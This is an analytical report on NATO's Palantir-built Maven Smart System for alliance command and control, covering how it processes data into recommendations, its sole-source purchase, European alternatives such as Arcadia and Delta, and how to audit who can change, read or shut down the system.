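# AI decision support in alliance command and control: reliability and oversight in multinational operations

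## NATO's AI command platform and what it does

The Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO) is a software platform for the headquarters that plan and run NATO's military operations. It combines data from separate military systems on a shared map and lets staff search and analyse the data with artificial intelligence. Palantir, a US company that specialises in combining large bodies of data for governments and businesses, developed the platform. NATO bought it in March 2025. In June 2026 officials announced that it met all of the headquarters' requirements and was cleared to run on the alliance's classified network. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes it as NATO's "first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system".

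The US armed forces have their own version of the product, which has a longer record, including use in war. The name US Maven distinguishes it from MSS NATO. The same company makes both, but they serve different users and run on different networks with different data, so a result from one is at best weak evidence about the other.

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. A platform like MSS NATO supplies some of the systems and changes some of the procedures, but it does not supply any of the authority.

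### Who commands what in NATO

NATO has almost no combat forces of its own. Its 32 member nations own the troops, ships and aircraft, gather most of the intelligence, and decide what to lend to the alliance and on what conditions. Their representatives on the North Atlantic Council take political decisions by consensus. NATO's military command structure is under the Military Committee, where the nations' chiefs of defence meet, and has two strategic commands. Allied Command Transformation works on future concepts, training and technology. Allied Command Operations (ACO) is responsible for "the planning and execution of all Alliance ...", according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* (2024).

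ACO's commander is the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), always a US general or admiral, who also commands US forces in Europe. SACEUR's headquarters, the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), is near Mons in Belgium. SHAPE has three joint force commands below it, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in Virginia. "Joint" means each can direct land, air and naval forces together. ACO also has separate commands for air, land and sea.

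The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs the alliance's shared information systems. It signed the deal with Palantir and delivers the platform to ACO. Task Force Maven, a team at SHAPE, manages the platform's introduction. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that the team has eight people and is led by a US Army colonel, Arnel David. Much of what outsiders know about MSS NATO comes from his public remarks.

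NCIA buys the platform, ACO uses it, and the nations own most of its inputs and nearly all the forces that could act on its outputs. This division makes NATO's problem much more complicated than that of a single country's army buying the same software.

### Decision support and weapon control

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and give people assessments or recommendations to inform their decisions. An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets after activation without further human action. MSS NATO is a decision-support system. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists its functions as combining intelligence, supporting targeting, showing commanders the state of the battlefield, helping with plans and speeding up decisions. Much of the daily work is simpler. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven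 AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* gives examples of what staff look up in Maven: the supply status of a friendly unit, targeting data on a potential adversary, and social-media reports of local unrest. Without such a system, officers may spend hours or days finding the same facts in incompatible databases.

Decision support is less separate from weapon control than the definitions suggest. In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan (2026) describes conversations with Palantir staff about the Palantir Platform, the software underlying the Maven products. In one of their examples, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead told her that each military can choose how much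 to automate, within the law.

That account concerns the underlying platform and does not show how NATO has configured its own version. But NATO's officers describe a similar aim. David told the AFCEA conference that the team was working to connect "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it. Whether "decision support" is an accurate label therefore depends on the configuration, and on whether the person who approves an output has the time and evidence to refuse it.

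### Four layers

MSS NATO has roughly four layers: servers and networks at the bottom, then data and their ontology, then applications, and the AI models that the applications use.

In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David says that the platform runs on NATO's servers in a NATO data centre and that NATO controls all software revisions and updates. Palantir's representative adds that NATO personnel operate it. Because the network is classified, AI models have to run inside the protected environment, so the platform can't simply be connected to the newest commercial AI service.

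NATO's older systems structure their data differently. An intelligence database might list a battalion as a "unit" with a name and a parent formation, while an operations log records an "incident" involving the same battalion with a time and a grid reference, and neither system can link the two entries. The platform's ontology is a shared model of objects (units, places, targets) and their relations. Engineers map each source to this model so that a search for the battalion finds both entries. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, told SIGNAL Media that the sources include NATO's joint targeting system, its Intelligence Functional Services, and Joint Operations Center Watch, a system for operations centres.

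In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan (2026) reports David's statement that the platform complies with STANAGs 4774 and 4778. Of these two NATO standardisation agreements, 4774 covers the format of a security label and 4778 covers how the label is attached to data.

Applications are the tools that staff open on their screens. Palantir's engineers provide the base, but officers and civilian staff build many of the applications themselves. NCIA (2025) describes a hackathon at SHAPE in November 2025, where five teams chosen from 31 proposals had one day of training and three days of building. The winning team made a tool for detecting hostile drones, sorting them by urgency and supporting decisions about them. Staff can try out an idea quickly when they can build an application in three days, but somebody then has to test and maintain the resulting military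 software.

The platform also has non-combat uses. *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026) describes how staff at the centre in Stavanger, Norway, use it to build exercises, including automated drafting of the long list of incidents that controllers feed to the players. David told the conference that the team had integrated outside companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom. Ten more prototypes were coming through DIANA, NATO's programme for new defence technology, from 425 applications.

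The platform can call on separate AI models. Some find patterns in images or other data, while large language models summarise documents, answer questions in ordinary language and draft text. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a SHAPE statement reposted by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, says that MSS NATO supports any AI model and gives the French company Mistral AI and the US company Meta as examples. In US Maven, Anthropic's Claude powered the language functions until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its removal, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

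An error can start in any layer and look much the same to the user, so blaming "the AI" often doesn't identify the cause. For example, a vehicle may appear in the wrong place on the map because of an old image, a faulty mapping between two databases, a badly written filter in an application or a model's mistake.

### From a satellite image to a recommendation

*NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*, a summary of reporting in *The Times* by the Italian outlet Startmag, describes a NATO scenario in which the platform would quickly flag the movement if Russia moved soldiers of its 76th Air Assault Division close to the Estonian border. NATO has not published the steps between the movement and the alert. CSIS's public account of US Maven shows how several of them can work, and a hypothetical case can fill in the rest.

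Suppose a commercial satellite image reaches MSS NATO with metadata giving the time, place, supplier and any limits on its use. A nation may have marked it "not for targeting". Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that the platform can carry this tag in the image's metadata and keep the image out of targeting workflows, so users don't have to remember the restriction.

A computer-vision model searches an image and marks a patch of pixels as a probable armoured vehicle. US Maven displays such a detection in a yellow box. An analyst then confirms, corrects or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, the alliance has a report of an armoured vehicle.

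The report now enters the ontology as an object with a type, a position and a time. Software or an analyst may link it to other objects, such as the road, a nearby barracks, earlier sightings and perhaps the 76th Division. Linking it to the division is a much bigger claim than linking it to the road, because the image can show a vehicle but usually cannot show whose it is. Evidence for that must come from another source.

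The vehicle then appears as a symbol on the map of every user with permission to see it. At 8:00, the symbol still shows the vehicle's position at 6:10.

An application compares the sighting with the past month and finds far more vehicles on that road than usual. A language model drafts a two-sentence explanation, and the application recommends that the duty officer send a surveillance drone for a second look. In a targeting case, the recommendation would instead concern how to strike the target. The US Defense Department's public demonstrations show a user of US Maven selecting a detected target and comparing the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks these options. The tag on the image permits the drone flight but should prevent the image from being used in a strike recommendation.

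The officer makes the decision from a short text that is several steps removed from the pixels, and each step can omit some of the uncertainty in the one before. A symbol on a map looks the same whether the model was highly or only moderately confident. The officer can trace an output back through these steps using its provenance, the record of where the underlying data came from, how old they are, and what people and software did to them. Without that record, the officer can only accept the recommendation or ignore it.

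### From Project Maven to MSS NATO

The platform's name comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence. US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so the project's first task was to have software pick out objects in it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

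Breaking Defense dates the Maven Smart System to 2021 and describes it as a spin-off of the earlier image-recognition work, built to combine databases that the US military had kept separate. "Maven" can therefore mean a Pentagon programme with many parts, the US platform, or NATO's platform, and press coverage often switches between these meanings.

In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million for the US system, and in 2025 the ceiling rose to almost $1.3 billion. The most striking performance figures are for this system. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people with US Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. It also reports that US Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible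 before. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. The figures do not show that rigour was maintained, because they measure how many targets a staff can process and not how many were the right ones.

NCIA and Palantir finalised NATO's purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, only six months after NATO had set out the requirement. In Wavell Room's *Making NATO More Agile and Lethal* (2025), David and two colleagues from the task force write that such a process had previously taken up to two decades, and insist that every step followed NATO's established procedures. They pushed the purchase through and write as advocates. The allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that Maven was already in use in nine NATO nations (*NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, 2025).

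Staff first used MSS NATO in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence, in May 2025. In August, more than 100 people trained on it in Stavanger ahead of a larger exercise, Steadfast Duel, which David called ACO's first real test of the technology. Joint Force Command Brunssum led the system's introduction at the level below SHAPE.

The extent of the platform's deployment at any given time is harder to establish than the announcements suggest. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre described it in August 2025 as deployed across ACO. Seven months later, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander at Norfolk, told Rozouvan that SHAPE and Brunssum had it and that installation at Norfolk would begin in April or May (*NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, 2026). The next Steadfast Deterrence exercise, which was close by then, brought together staff from all ACO headquarters and all 32 nations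 and gave them an opportunity to work with the platform (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes*, 2026).

On 22 June 2026 MSS NATO reached what SHAPE calls "full technical operational capability". NCIA, which supplied the system, informed SHAPE by letter that it met all of ACO's requirements, and NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately approved it for the classified network. Several outlets shortened the phrase to "full operational capability", and Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November 2026, has only "initial operating capability". SHAPE's wording is the best guide, and the word "technical" matters because NCIA's confirmation covered the system's delivery, not its use. In the same statement SHAPE looked ahead to further implementation across ACO's subordinate headquarters, so getting people to use it was still under way.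 By late November, Forces News reports, everyone in ACO had access, and a rollout to the rest of NATO was expected to follow.

### How large it is

David told SIGNAL Media that MSS NATO had more than 10,000 users, but this figure does not show how many of them rely on the platform daily. US Maven reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 a year later by extrapolating from Palantir's claimed growth rate.

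There are about 50 applications. David said "under 50" at the AFCEA conference shortly before the June milestone, and more than 50 in a 30 June post that Rozouvan quotes. David also told the conference that the team had connected 15 systems in less than a year. US Central Command's installation of US Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. One system can supply several data sources, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that NATO's integration work is at an early stage.

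NATO has not disclosed what it paid for the platform. Some press reports give a figure of 480 million, which matches the US Army's 2024 contract, but no official source has confirmed that NATO paid the same amount.

### What the purchase leaves NATO to work out

NATO relies on Palantir for the platform's software, but David says it has "full sovereignty" because it owns the data and the machines. He does not address who could repair or replace the software if Palantir, or the US government, stopped cooperating. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, said that Palantir currently has "no real competitor", according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. Some allies are uneasy about that. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and the French army has tested its own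 command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Tallinn think tank ICDS, argues that US and European policies on military AI are diverging and that European allies need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States.

Training is another issue. David complained to Forces News about a "frozen middle" of colonels and their peers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Their reluctance is an obstacle, but it would be worse if staff trusted the system too readily, and a campaign to win over sceptics can have that effect. Morley was more guarded about how much is understood: "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

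The official figures cover the number of users, applications and connected systems, but not the share of detections, summaries or recommendations that turned out to be correct. Security accreditation, which is permission to run on a classified network, does not measure that accuracy either.

Authority may be the hardest of the four because software cannot settle it. Staff at Brunssum might receive a recommendation to use one nation's aircraft, based on a second nation's satellite image and a third nation's intelligence report. Someone must have the authority to approve it, and each of the three nations may have reserved the right to veto it.

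## Choosing between one shared platform and several connected ones

NATO's members run dozens of command systems, and many of them cannot easily exchange data. The alliance has three ways to deal with this. It can buy one commercial platform for everybody. It can let each nation keep its own system and agree on common standards for exchanging data. Or the allies can build and own a platform together. NATO has combined the first two by buying MSS NATO for its own headquarters and letting each nation choose what its own forces use.

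Buying a platform is the quickest option. NATO took six months to go from requirement to purchase and another fifteen to reach full accreditation. NATO's price is secret, but Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million for five years of Maven, or about $60 million a year for one country's armed forces. *Czar czy czort?* (Świerczyński, 2026) calls this a "subscription", so Poland will have to renew it or move to another system when it runs out. Users of one platform can share a data model, which makes exchanging data fairly easy. But changing supplier gets harder with every application that staff build on the platform, because each one would have to be rebuilt elsewhere.

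With common standards, a nation can replace its software without asking anyone, as long as the new system still produces data in the agreed format. But each nation pays for its own complete system, so the alliance buys similar software many times over. Standards also become outdated, and *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, gives the example of Link 16, the military data link. Computers of the 1990s could not have handled raw radar data from every sensor, so a ship or a missile battery has to turn its radar echoes into confirmed targets before sharing them over Link 16. It discards the echoes it can't identify, even though a second sensor's data might have shown that one of them was an aircraft.

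A platform the allies built themselves would give them the most control and probably take the longest. The nearest evidence is a national project, Artemis, which France started in 2017 to give its military intelligence service an equivalent of Gotham, an older Palantir product. The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* puts the cost at more than €120 million by 2024, and quotes a French military engineer who admitted in 2026 that Artemis could not yet designate targets. In a multinational version, the allies would also have to agree on requirements. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) warns that fully sovereign European infrastructure would be "hugely expensive and take years, perhaps even decades". The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about $3 trillion over ten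 years, but that figure covers cloud services, data centres and language-model training for the whole continent, so it is no guide to the price of a command platform.

### 496 connections or 32

Suppose each of the 32 nations has one command system. If every system exchanges data directly with every other, engineers have to build and maintain a link for each pair, or 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 links. If the systems connect through a hub instead, each nation needs only one adapter to translate between its own format and the hub's, or 32 in total. Adding a 33rd system would require 32 new links without the hub, but only one adapter with it.

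ECFR points out that the army, navy and air force of one country often run different systems, so the real gap between the number of links and adapters is wider. With three systems per nation, there would be 96 systems, requiring either 4,560 links to connect every pair or 96 adapters, one for each system.

Hubs appeal to alliances because each nation has to write only one adapter, rather than one for each partner. A common standard has the same advantage without a central platform, since any two nations that have written adapters to the standard can exchange data. The smaller number of adapters is therefore a good reason not to link systems pair by pair, but it is no reason to prefer a commercial hub to a standard.

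The number of adapters also doesn't show who controls the common format. The format's custodian decides when everybody upgrades and what they can add. Suppose it requires every detection to carry a confidence score. The number of adapters stays at 32, but all 32 nations have to change and retest theirs, and a nation with a slow supplier may drop off the shared map until it has finished. If the custodian also sells software, its own products will fit the new format from the first day. A nation that buys a new type of sensor has to wait until the custodian adds that sensor's data to the format.

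ECFR describes an example of this from outside C2, the Government Reference Architecture, which is new US software for operating and integrating drones from different manufacturers. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution, and system developers at two European drone makers said in interviews that they could not see substantial parts of the code. Some of it falls under ITAR, the US rules on arms exports, which could let Washington restrict the sale of European drones that use it. A similar restriction at first prevented Ukraine from firing Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles supplied by Britain and France at targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data required US approval.

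The two examples show that control of one component can be enough to decide how an ally uses a whole weapon. Neither involves MSS NATO or shows that the US government has comparable control over it. In MSS NATO the ontology serves as the common format, so the power to change the ontology matters more than how many adapters NATO has to write.

### A purchase without competing bids

According to The European Conservative, Admiral Vandier told POLITICO that NATO bought an off-the-shelf product already in US use, without a competition, because this was the fastest way to meet an urgent need. He said Palantir has no real competitor, though The Wald Brief's fuller quotation includes the qualifier "as far as I know". He called the development of alternatives a race in which Europeans must produce something relevant within months or years, not a decade.

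Vandier said this in May 2026, more than a year after the purchase, so it is a judgement on the market and not a record of how NATO compared products beforehand. General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, made a similar point when he told Reuters that he had yet to find anything that combined such diverse data so flexibly (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, November 2026). These are informed opinions from senior users, but neither man cites a side-by-side test. NATO also passed up an early chance to check how Maven works with other systems. An official told Rozouvan in April 2025 that the alliance would demonstrate Maven at that year's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), where engineers check whether allied systems can exchange data, but for technical reasons would not officially test it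 alongside other products.

A year later NATO did hold a competition, for a narrower job. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026) describes contracts that the agency signed on 7 July with Palantir, the US defence company Anduril and the French firm Athea. Each company installs its platform in NATO's environments, and NATO evaluates all three against its operational requirements and in realistic mission scenarios. The companies then make their final offers, and NATO picks one. This order gives NATO leverage, because bidders set their price and terms while they can still lose. Athea, the joint venture of Atos and Thales that took over Artemis in 2019, won one of the contracts despite years of delay on that project.

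NATO might well have chosen Maven even after a competition of this kind for MSS NATO, but the competition would have produced measured results on NATO's own data and at least one other price. It would also have given NATO its best chance to negotiate terms, such as the right to export the whole ontology in a documented format.

Delay is also a risk. An analyst in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) calls the speed of the six-month purchase "insane by defence standards", because software typically takes years to buy, certify and deploy and is out of date by then. France lost years on a second project, SIA C2, a data-analysis system for its armed services. The military cancelled it in 2025 after repeated technical failures and bought SitaWare, a Danish product, instead.

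NATO took 21 months to get from the requirement to full accreditation. A six-month trial of rival products would have extended that to 27 months if none of the work overlapped, so NATO was not choosing between six months and a decade. The delay would have kept NATO from using the platform in its May 2025 exercise. That seems acceptable in exchange for evidence and bargaining power, though it is easier to say so in hindsight. NATO has not published any measure of how much the platform improves a headquarters' work, so outsiders can't tell how much a six-month delay would have mattered.

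### Four nations, four answers

The Wald Brief counted nineteen European countries, including France, that used some Palantir software in May 2026. A government deciding about Maven is therefore often deciding how much more to rely on a supplier it already uses.

Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command, ruled out Palantir in April 2026. He objected to giving industry staff access to the national database, which he called "simply inconceivable at the moment" (Rommen, 2026, *NATO drills*). By November Germany had shortlisted a handful of other products and aimed to deploy one from 2027. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that none would match Palantir's but that they should achieve about 80% of what Germany needs within a year, The Jerusalem Post reports. The source did not say what the other 20% covers. It could be minor conveniences or targeting,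 so the figure doesn't show whether the alternatives would be good enough.

German companies see a chance to compete with Palantir. Helsing, a defence firm, launched a rival product called Clarity in November. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that Clarity runs hundreds of military AI agents on the customer's own servers. Helsing said it could deliver a first version to the German brigade in Lithuania within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). Palantir still hopes to change the German government's mind.

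France is building its own system, Arcadia, with Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French Army, called it "our response to Maven" and questioned whether France should adopt Maven "blindly". The argument for Arcadia is technical as well as political. It links command posts to servers in the field through a mesh network. French officials say that units could keep working if an enemy cut part of the network, and they regard Maven's architecture as more centralised. Rommen reports that France had tested Arcadia at home and in Romania and would take it to CWIX in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. A good result there would show that Arcadia can exchange data with allied systems, but not that its assessments are as useful as Maven's. France's procurement agency plans to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready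 for the field by mid-2027, a date that deserves some scepticism after Artemis.

Justel said European partners tell him they took Maven because they had no alternative and would switch to a European one. Germany's reaction to Arcadia suggests this is optimistic. In internal government notes obtained by Politico, German officials worried that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, since all its data and technology come from French firms. The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* adds that the European Commission turned Arcadia down as a defence project of common interest, which cost it €3.3 million in planned EU grants. The two governments had tried to play down the disagreement in July with a joint declaration, described in The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*.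 They agreed to examine "a European sovereign digital backbone" and named both Arcadia and "comparable German solutions", which so far means two national projects.

The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants to stop depending on it. The government, as well as parliament, wants an alternative within two years. Rommen reports that Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, set out that aim in the House of Representatives. In November Boswijk told Reuters that the military was meeting potential suppliers and would probably combine Dutch and other European products. Europe has plenty of knowledge in this area, he said, "but it's very fragmented, and that is the problem".

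Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year contract for Maven on 27 November 2026, and the term will start when the country's cyber command puts the system into service, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). The Polish installation is code-named Saturn. *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that the ministry called Maven "the most mature and operationally proven solution" that met the army's requirements. Świerczyński writes that the army had studied the system for three years, and that its own attempts to build one could not catch up within a few years. Poland is still trying to build its own, and Spider's Web's *Wojsko Polskie zbuduje własny system obronny. Odetnie się od zagranicznych sieci* (2026) reports billions of złoty in further funding for home-grown military AI.

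Some people in Poland did not accept the ministry's reasons. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the deal would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European alternatives. Protesters demanded an independent public audit before the signing and a debate in parliament. The government relied on checks by its special services instead of an audit that critics could read.

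Germany and Poland both say they want to keep control of their data, yet they reached opposite decisions. Daum objected to giving company staff access to the database. The Polish ministry says that Palantir will have no access to the data, the encryption keys or the system itself, and will be unable to shut the system down remotely. This disagreement is partly factual, so technical inspection could narrow it. The French and Dutch object to relying on an American supplier at all, and changing who controls the servers and keys would not resolve that objection.

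Poland's choice also shows how a hub can create a de facto standard. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system* (2026) reports that officials assessed how well each solution would work with NATO's operational and strategic commands. Those commands had already bought Maven. NATO doesn't require members to buy the same system, but its own purchase makes Palantir's product the safer choice for members that want to be compatible, and each new buyer strengthens that case.

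### Connecting from outside

A nation that refuses Maven is still part of NATO's system. German and French officers who serve in NATO headquarters can use MSS NATO there, whatever their armies use at home. Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, a German officer in a NATO post, said that members can choose other software but must make sure it connects to NATO's programs, according to Particle.news' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir’s Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*. So a nation that chooses other software has to do the work of connecting it and cover the cost.

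In a simplified case, a German brigade in Lithuania spots a column of vehicles and records it in German software. An adapter converts the record into an agreed NATO format with a security label. A controlled gateway passes it from the German network to NATO's, where MSS NATO maps it to the ontology and displays a symbol to staff at Brunssum. Orders, warnings and other nations' reports have to travel back the same way.

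The rules for such exchanges come largely from Federated Mission Networking (FMN), a NATO framework of standards that lets nations connect their networks for an operation. Rommen reports that France designed Arcadia to comply with FMN. Palantir said in June 2026 that Maven was in line with FMN's principles and moving towards full certification, so NATO's hub had not yet completed the process meant to let outsiders connect. Palantir also said it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia", according to a report on Webull.

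The outside nation receives only the facts that the standard has fields for. If the format has fields for a vehicle's type, position and time but none for the drone footage or the analyst's doubts, Brunssum receives a report that is cleaner and appears more certain than the one the brigade wrote. German staff at home also can't open the applications that other headquarters use to plan with the data.

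Poor connections between systems can stay hidden for a long time because staff work around them, retyping reports from one screen to another or sending them by email. The same vehicle appears twice on the map, once from each system. An exercise can reveal these problems if someone measures how long a national report takes to reach NATO's map and which of its fields arrive. Engineers should repeat the measurement after every upgrade, since an adapter that worked before may start dropping a field without anybody noticing.

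### Open code and the example of Delta

At their summit in Ankara in July 2026, the allies pledged to develop drones, a warfighting cloud and AI models, and to make them interoperable. The pledge does not specify who will write the standards and maintain the software. ECFR proposes that all participating governments be able to read the source code, and that an independent multinational authority certify, manage and distribute it. Its model is Linux, the open-source operating system that many companies use and adapt but none controls. If the United States resists, ECFR argues, the EU should build its own architecture with Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and Ukraine.

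The drone case above shows the attraction. A government that can read the code can check what it does, and no single government could withhold an update. ECFR concedes that a parallel architecture would be expensive but argues that losing control of military software could cost more, though it estimates neither cost.

The comparison with Linux is weaker than it looks. ECFR credits the Linux Foundation with maintaining and certifying the core, but a network of maintainers decides which changes go into it. Many of the programmers work for companies that need Linux for their own products. A NATO authority would have to find and pay such people, and many of them would need security clearances. Anyone who dislikes a decision about Linux can copy the code and develop a separate version. That freedom keeps Linux open, but if five allies did the same with a NATO platform, they would again have to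 write adapters between their systems. Palantir has no obvious reason to hand over its source code, so the authority would have to start from something else while NATO's headquarters still needed a working system.

Ukraine's command system, Delta, is the best evidence that building one can succeed. It came out of Aerorozvidka, which began as a volunteer group, and Ukraine controls the system. ECFR says that Delta, unlike the systems of European armies, gives all the armed forces a single architecture and connects sensors, weapons and units from any branch or manufacturer. It takes in raw data such as drone footage and radar returns, which Link 16 was not designed to carry. ECFR also thinks that commentators underrate Delta's part in Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026, though the software's contribution is hard to separate from that of the drones.

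But Ukraine has one government, which can order every branch of its forces onto the same system, and it has been fighting for survival. NATO has 32 governments, and two of the largest could not agree on whose software to build on. Besides Delta, Ukraine's forces also make wide use of Maven, according to The Jerusalem Post, and The Wald Brief reports that they sometimes combine Delta with Palantir's software. So the strongest example of a home-built system comes from a country that kept its own core system but also adopted software that already worked.

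This suggests a smaller version of ECFR's proposal, in which the multinational authority would own the interface and leave the code to suppliers. It would publish the data formats and the ontology's definitions, decide on changes to them, and test every adapter against them, including Palantir's. Vandier has similarly argued that NATO should push companies towards interoperable systems so that nations can switch or rotate suppliers. The authority could start work while MSS NATO stays in service, and Arcadia, Saturn and whatever Germany picks could all connect on the same terms. However, this arrangement would not give any government the right to see what Palantir's own code does.

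## Checking who can change, read or stop the system

NATO says that it has "full sovereignty" over MSS NATO, while critics of the purchase think it has given sovereignty away. The word is too broad for either side to prove its case. Supplier dependence is the degree to which the alliance cannot run, change or replace the system without a particular company or that company's government, and it is easier to examine piece by piece. An audit can take the platform's four layers and ask the same six questions about each:

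1. Who owns it? Ownership decides what NATO may go on using when a contract ends.
2. Who holds administrator access? An administrator can create accounts and change permissions, and can often read data that the job doesn't require.
3. Who approves updates? The approver can keep an unwanted change out, but only somebody with the source code can write a repair.
4. Who can read the data? This includes people who see copies, such as an engineer who receives an error report with a piece of the database in it.
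5. Who can withdraw the service, and how quickly?
6. Whose law reaches the provider? A company has to obey the courts and government of its home country, whatever it has promised a customer.

Almost everything the public knows about control of MSS NATO comes from officials and the company, and an official's word is the weakest kind of evidence about who can change, read or stop the system. An auditor would want to read the contract, export the list of accounts, compare the log of changes with the updates NATO approved, and record the traffic leaving the network.

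### What NATO and Palantir have said

The official case rests on NATO owning the data and servers and controlling updates. Fiona Bradley of Palantir goes further, saying that the alliance owns all the MSS NATO software and that Palantir owns none of its customers' data, according to SIGNAL Media.

Her claim about the software could mean that NATO has a permanent right to use its copy. NATO could then keep running the platform after the contract ended, but could not legally or practically rewrite it. The claim could also mean that NATO has rights to the source code, which would be much more valuable, or it could cover only the applications that NATO's staff built. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre says Palantir "developed, delivered and implemented" the software, so the company presumably still has the code and the people who understand it. The contract would show which reading is correct, but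 it is not public.

NATO gains advantages by owning the data and the machines rather than renting a company's cloud service, but most of the audit's questions remain unanswered.

The Decoder's *Project Maven reaches Europe* lists Amazon Web Services among the companies that supported Palantir's work on Project Maven, the American programme. When NATO announced its purchase of MSS NATO, it warned against confusing the two, DefenseScoop reported, although both include Palantir's AI. If MSS NATO runs in NATO's own data centres, as Colonel David told SIGNAL Media, Amazon cannot be hosting it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that a separate NATO body has bought cloud services from Google, but that contract does not cover MSS NATO.

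The table gives the publicly available answers for MSS NATO. Palantir's core program spans the data and application layers, so its entries appear only under applications.

| | Servers and networks | Data and ontology | Applications | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | NATO | NATO and the nations own the data; rights to the ontology's design not public | NATO, according to Palantir; rights to the source code not public | Mistral AI and Meta developed the models that NATO names; licence terms not public |
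| **Administrator access** | NATO personnel operate the system; list of accounts not public | NATO personnel set the data rules; whether company staff could override them not public | Not public | Not public |
| **Approval of updates** | NATO for software; hardware not public | NATO | NATO | NATO, if "all software" includes models; who tests a new model not public |
| **Access to data** | Not public | Users, within the limits that nations set; company staff's access not public | Not public | Not public |
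| **Power to withdraw** | NATO; maintenance contracts not public | Each nation can hold back its own data | Nobody outside NATO can do it remotely, according to Palantir; licence and support terms not public | Not public |
| **Law that reaches the provider** | Hardware suppliers not public | The law of each nation that supplies data | US law for Palantir; other countries' laws for outside developers | French law for Mistral AI, US law for Meta |

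Some of the gaps in the public record are justified, because a published list of administrators would help attackers. NATO's Security Accreditation Board presumably saw many of the answers before it cleared the platform for the classified network. But the nations whose data are in the system have a stronger claim to know than the public does, and NCIA could give their security authorities a completed audit without publishing it.

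The application layer will need the most frequent checks because its list of suppliers keeps growing. According to AFCEA, the first integrations by outside companies came out of an industry day that Task Force Maven held in November 2025. The ten prototypes from the DIANA programme add more. Each integration brings a new developer who might need an account, send updates or go out of business.

### What "no kill switch" covers

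Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice president for the UK and Europe, gave the company's main assurance in Brussels on 21 October 2026, a week after Ukraine lost part of a US satellite service. "There are no kill switches," he said, as quoted in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026). He said neither Palantir nor the US government could access the Maven software and turn it off, either at NATO's headquarters or in the European armed forces that use it.

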